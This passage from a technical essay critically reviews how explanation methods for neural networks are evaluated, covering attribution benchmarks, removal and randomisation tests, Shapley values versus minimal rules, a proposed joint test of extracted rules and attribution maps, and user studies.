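Exact scores seem to offer a better standard. Monke and colleagues compared the scores from RENTT, their method for converting a network into a tree, with those from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. BreakDown fixes the features at their actual values one after another and records how the average prediction changes. The tests used two artificial functions and seven real datasets. Most of the networks had hidden layers of eight and four units.

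Monke and colleagues compared methods by relative error, the root-mean-square difference between two methods' scores divided by the average score. On tasks where the network predicts a number, the other methods differed from RENTT by 153% to 549%. On classification tasks, they differed from RENTT by 1,696% to 10,379% but from one another by at most 496%. Monke and colleagues conclude that the existing methods fail to reproduce the true importance of the features.

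The scores differ partly because RENTT measures contributions from zero, while SHAP and BreakDown measure them from the average prediction. In the function $4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, the average of $x_1$ was about 0.1. When $x_1$ equals this average, RENTT gives it a contribution of about 0.4 and SHAP gives it 0, and both are correct. For $|x|$, the SHAP and BreakDown scores matched RENTT's after a correction for a constant offset of 0.5. Monke and colleagues deliberately left such offsets uncorrected because they consider them part of each method.

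The largest percentages must also have another cause. If the denominator were the average absolute score, the relative error for $d$ features could not exceed $2\sqrt{d}$. For the six features of the Car Evaluation dataset, that limit is about 490%, yet the reported errors are 8,099% to 10,379%. Splitting each feature into several yes-or-no columns would raise the limit, but it would still be far below those errors. Probably positive and negative scores cancelled in the denominator and made it very small, or the error included the constants that each method adds to its scores.

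A further comparison covers measures for whole datasets. For the same linear function, Shapley Effects gave $x_1$ a score of 0.057 and $x_2$ a score of 0.0034. The ratio is about 17, whereas the coefficients have a ratio of 4, and Monke and colleagues count this as a misrepresentation. But Shapley Effects divide up the variance of the output. In a linear function with independent features, the share of a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ is

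$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

so two equally variable features with coefficients 4 and 1 should have a ratio of 16. The scores fit this well, since both imply a variance of about 0.0035. The method answered a different question, and answered it correctly. Monke and colleagues do acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison may favour the one its designers prefer.

They also applied each method to a network and to its equivalent tree. The two should get the same scores. When the task was to predict a number, BreakDown's scores typically differed by less than 5%, and those of LIME and SHAP by 2% to 58%. On most classification tasks, BreakDown's scores differed by over 200%, and those of the other two methods by up to 277%.

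Monke and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods depend on how a model is implemented. However, all three methods use only a model's outputs, so apart from random sampling they can't distinguish two models whose outputs are always the same. More likely, the network and the tree gave different outputs on some of the artificial inputs that the methods generate, since these can fall into branches that RENTT leaves out. Comparing probabilities with the values before the softmax would also produce large differences. One could check by comparing the outputs of the network and the tree on the artificial inputs, and by running each method twice on the same network.

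### Removing features

A removal test, such as the deletion test that Lim and colleagues used, doesn't need a known correct answer, but its result depends on what replaces the removed features. At B, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers $g$ by 2 and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 1, so occlusion and Shapley values score better. If the test instead replaces features with 1.5, removing $x_1$ lowers $g$ by 0.5 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1, so gradient times input and integrated gradients score better.

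Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured this problem in seven language models on four tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then checked how often this preserved more of the prediction than keeping the same number of random tokens. For one model and task, the tokens with the highest attention scores beat random ones 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. The removal method changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 such comparisons.

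With deletion, 18 of 56 sets of scores did worse than randomly chosen tokens, and 14 of those 18 came from gradients. Some were only just below 50%, but a test without a random comparison would have missed even the bad ones, because deleting most of a text nearly always damages the prediction, whichever tokens are removed.

A network's behaviour on a damaged input may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues, addresses this by retraining the network on data without the top features and measuring the loss of accuracy. Retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different network. If two features carry the same information, the new network can learn to use the second where the original used the first. ROAR is even less suitable for layer rules, because the retrained network has no unit that corresponds to the original "unit 66".

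Khakzar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoid removing anything from real images. They keep the network fixed and use optimisation to create patches with a known effect on it. In one design, a patch raises the output for one class but has no effect on another, so a map for the second class should ignore it. In a second design, either of two patches is enough to produce the full output, so both should get equal credit. This second design would be a good test for M-of-N rules, which often have more true conditions than they need. However, the patches sit on images of random noise, and a method that handles those well may still fail on photographs.

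Bright or striking features can also get high importance scores regardless of their use. *Feature salience* (2026) tested this with watermarks on images. Whether the watermark was a useful clue to the class explained at most 3% of the variation in its scores. Inverting the colours, so that the watermark had low pixel values, lowered its scores for most methods. A heatmap that marks a bright stroke in a digit could have the same problem.

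### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. If it does, the map should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, starting from the output layer. It should also change when a new network is trained on randomly shuffled labels.

Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced maps that barely changed when the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became essentially unrelated to the original ones. But the outline of the object remained visible because these methods multiply by the input, so a person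 looking at the maps could easily miss the change.

Passing such a test doesn't show that a map is correct, and failing can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the experiment with images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. This is another reason, besides those Binder and colleagues gave, not to rank methods by such tests.

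The standard randomisation test, which randomises the network from the output downwards, would wrongly flag maps for a layer tree as faulty. A map for a unit in the fifth layer doesn't depend on later layers, so even a perfect map would stay unchanged until the randomisation reached that layer. The test should randomise the unit's own incoming weights and the layers below it.

### What complete scores can't determine

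Sarpong and Commey also discuss an impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) for methods whose scores are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. For sufficiently flexible models, answers based on these scores can be no better than guesses for some questions about how a feature affects the output near the input.

For example, the functions $F(x) = x$ and $G(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ are both 0 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 2$. With 0 as the baseline, any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give $x$ a score of 2 in both cases. But increasing $x$ slightly from 2 raises $F$ and lowers $G$. The score correctly describes the change from the baseline, but a reader can't infer from a pixel's high score what a small change to that pixel would do. The reader can calculate that from the exact formula for the linear region, but only for changes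 that stay within the region.

### Minimal rules and Shapley values

Marques-Silva and co-authors object to Shapley values because these values can conflict with logic. Their standard is the minimal sufficient set. The current values of the features in such a set guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other features take, and dropping any feature from the set removes that guarantee. Gopinath and colleagues' minimal assignments are sets of this kind for a layer rule. No minimal rule needs a feature that belongs to no minimal set, but that feature can still get the largest Shapley value.

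Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. A network returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns 4 if $x_2 = 0$ and 0 if $x_2 = 1$. At the input (1, 1), the only minimal rule is IF $x_1 = 1$ THEN the output is 1. If $v(S)$ is the average output when only the features in $S$ are known, and all four inputs are equally likely, then $v(\emptyset) = 1.5$, $v(\{x_1\}) = 1$, $v(\{x_2\}) = 0.5$ and $v(\{x_1, x_2\}) = 1$. The Shapley values are

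$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 1.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 1.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = -0.5$$

So the feature that guarantees the answer scores 0, and the unnecessary one gets all the credit.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they measure something different, since learning that $x_2 = 1$ does lower the expected output when $x_1$ is unknown. The example also depends on treating the outputs 0, 1 and 4 as numbers. If they were only class names, averaging them would make no sense. One can also keep Shapley's formula but set $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the answer and to 0 otherwise. The scores are then 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which matches the rule. The dispute is therefore mostly about the choice of $v$, but the objection still matters to anyone who prints Shapley values next to a rule, because readers will assume that high-scoring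 features are the ones the rule depends on.

Formal feature attribution computes scores from the rules. A feature's score is the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. If the inputs to the small network can't be negative, then at B either $x_1 = 2$ or $x_2 = 3$ alone guarantees the positive class, so each feature scores 1/2. For the layer rule "$h_1$ is OFF AND $h_2$ is ON", both values are needed, so each feature scores 1. The method handles OFF conditions and M-of-N rules without special treatment. However, an image can have an enormous number of minimal sets, and each must hold for every possible input, even unrealistic ones. The scores also don't show how strongly a feature affects the output.

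### Why two good halves can make a bad pair

In *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko suggest that rules and attribution can validate each other. They extracted 9,939 rules from a random forest that classified the movements of fishing vessels, and displayed them alongside average SHAP scores. Distance from port appeared in many rules for forward movement but had a low SHAP score. They concluded that distance helped to narrow down the cases but was not central to the decision.

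This reading is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm it. How often a feature appears in rules is a different quantity from how much it changes an average prediction, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues also removed rules that conflicted with expert knowledge. This makes the remaining rules easier to accept, but a developer looking for faults in the forest would want to see the removed ones.

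The small network shows that rules and attributions can mislead when combined, even if each is accurate on its own. A tree that assigns the positive class if $h_2 > 1$ and the negative class otherwise agrees with the network on all five example points. At A = (2, 1), the exact contributions to $g$ are 4 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers $h_2$ from 2 to 1, so the tree's condition fails. But a reader who sees the tree and the contributions together will probably conclude that $x_2$ has nothing to do with the condition.

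Replacing the map for $g$ with one for $h_2$ fixes this but creates the opposite problem. The new map correctly shows that $x_2$ matters to the condition, and the tree implies the class will switch when the condition fails. But $g$ is still 2 after the change, so the class stays positive.

### A joint test

A test of the pair has to follow a change all the way from the input to the condition and on to the output. It could work like this:

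1. Measure the tree's fidelity on new inputs, using the network's predictions and not the true labels.
2. Choose inputs for which reversing one condition would change the tree's class. For each, draw a map of the unit's distance from the threshold in that condition.
3. Change the features with the highest scores, using realistic replacement values fixed in advance.
4. Run the changed input through the network. Record whether the condition reversed, and whether the network's class changed to the tree's new class.
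5. Repeat this with the same number of randomly chosen features.
6. Where the class changed, run the changed input again with the unit held at its original value. If the class still changes, the effect didn't depend on that unit.

For the tree with the condition $h_2 > 1$, the test sets the top-scored feature to 0 at each of the three positive points:

| Input | Feature set to 0 | New $h_2$ | Tree's new class | New $g$ | Network's new class |
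|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | $x_1$ | 0 | negative | 0 | negative |
| B = (2, 3) | $x_2$ | 1 | negative | 2 | positive |
| D = (3, 1) | $x_1$ | 0 | negative | 0 | negative |

The condition reverses every time, so the map identified the right features, but the network's class changes only at A and D. At those two points, holding $h_2$ at its original value keeps the class positive, so the change did pass through $h_2$. At B, removing $x_2$ turns $h_1$ ON, which keeps $g$ positive. The tree misses this effect because it has no condition on $h_1$, even though it had perfect fidelity on the five points.

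The combination of results also helps to locate a fault:

| Condition reverses | Network's class changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the pair is right about this input, if step 6 confirms it |
| yes | no | other units compensate, or the network doesn't rely on the condition |
| no | yes | the features affect the output by another route |
| no | no | the map chose the wrong features, or the change was too small |

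Suppose a tree has 97% fidelity, conditions reverse in 80% of trials, and the class then changes as predicted in 60% of those. The combined explanation correctly predicts the whole sequence in only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of trials. Comparing this result with the one for random features shows whether it is good. With 100 reversed conditions, the 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a few images wouldn't be enough.

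The test has the same weaknesses as removal tests, and setting features to zero would again favour occlusion maps. For images, it is safer to replace the features with the matching part of a similar image from the other branch of the tree. If most of a digit's area must change before a condition reverses, the result is weak evidence about the original image.

No published study seems to have carried out all these steps on a layer tree. But Geng and colleagues' covering test checked the link from the input to the condition, and Gao and colleagues' word-deletion test checked the effect on the output. A single experiment could combine both checks using existing methods.

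More than one pair of rules and attributions may pass the same tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanations added after training aren't guaranteed to be faithful, because ordinary training doesn't tie the explanation's variables to the prediction, and that even faithful ones can be arbitrary. If two trees that use different units both pass, a developer should report both.

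### Studies with people

A combined explanation can pass every technical test and still be useless to its readers. Krishna and colleagues ran an online study in which 25 people, about half of them from industry, compared pairs of conflicting attribution maps for the COMPAS dataset. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose the study's version of SHAP in 66.7% of cases where it was an option and gradient times input in 7.0%. They often said they chose a method because it had a better theory or a newer paper, or because its result matched their intuition.

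Their most quoted figure is that 86% of responses (12 of 14 people) showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. A sample this small can't establish how common the problem is, but the reasons participants gave are still worrying, because intuition is a poor guide to what a network does. Basu and Chakraborty compared their test results with words that people had marked as evidence and found no detectable correlation in the three language models they checked.

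Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which misleading explanations persuaded experts to trust biased models, and in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing errors. Neither Kathirgamanathan and colleagues nor Monke and colleagues tested their explanations on users, though Monke and colleagues recommend doing so.

No user study seems to have tested layer-by-layer rules combined with attribution maps. A useful study would show some participants only the rules, some only the maps, and others both, then ask them to predict how the network will classify a changed image. If people with both do no better than people with only the rules, the maps aren't helping. Participants should also rate their confidence, since a convincing map could make them more confident without making their predictions more accurate.
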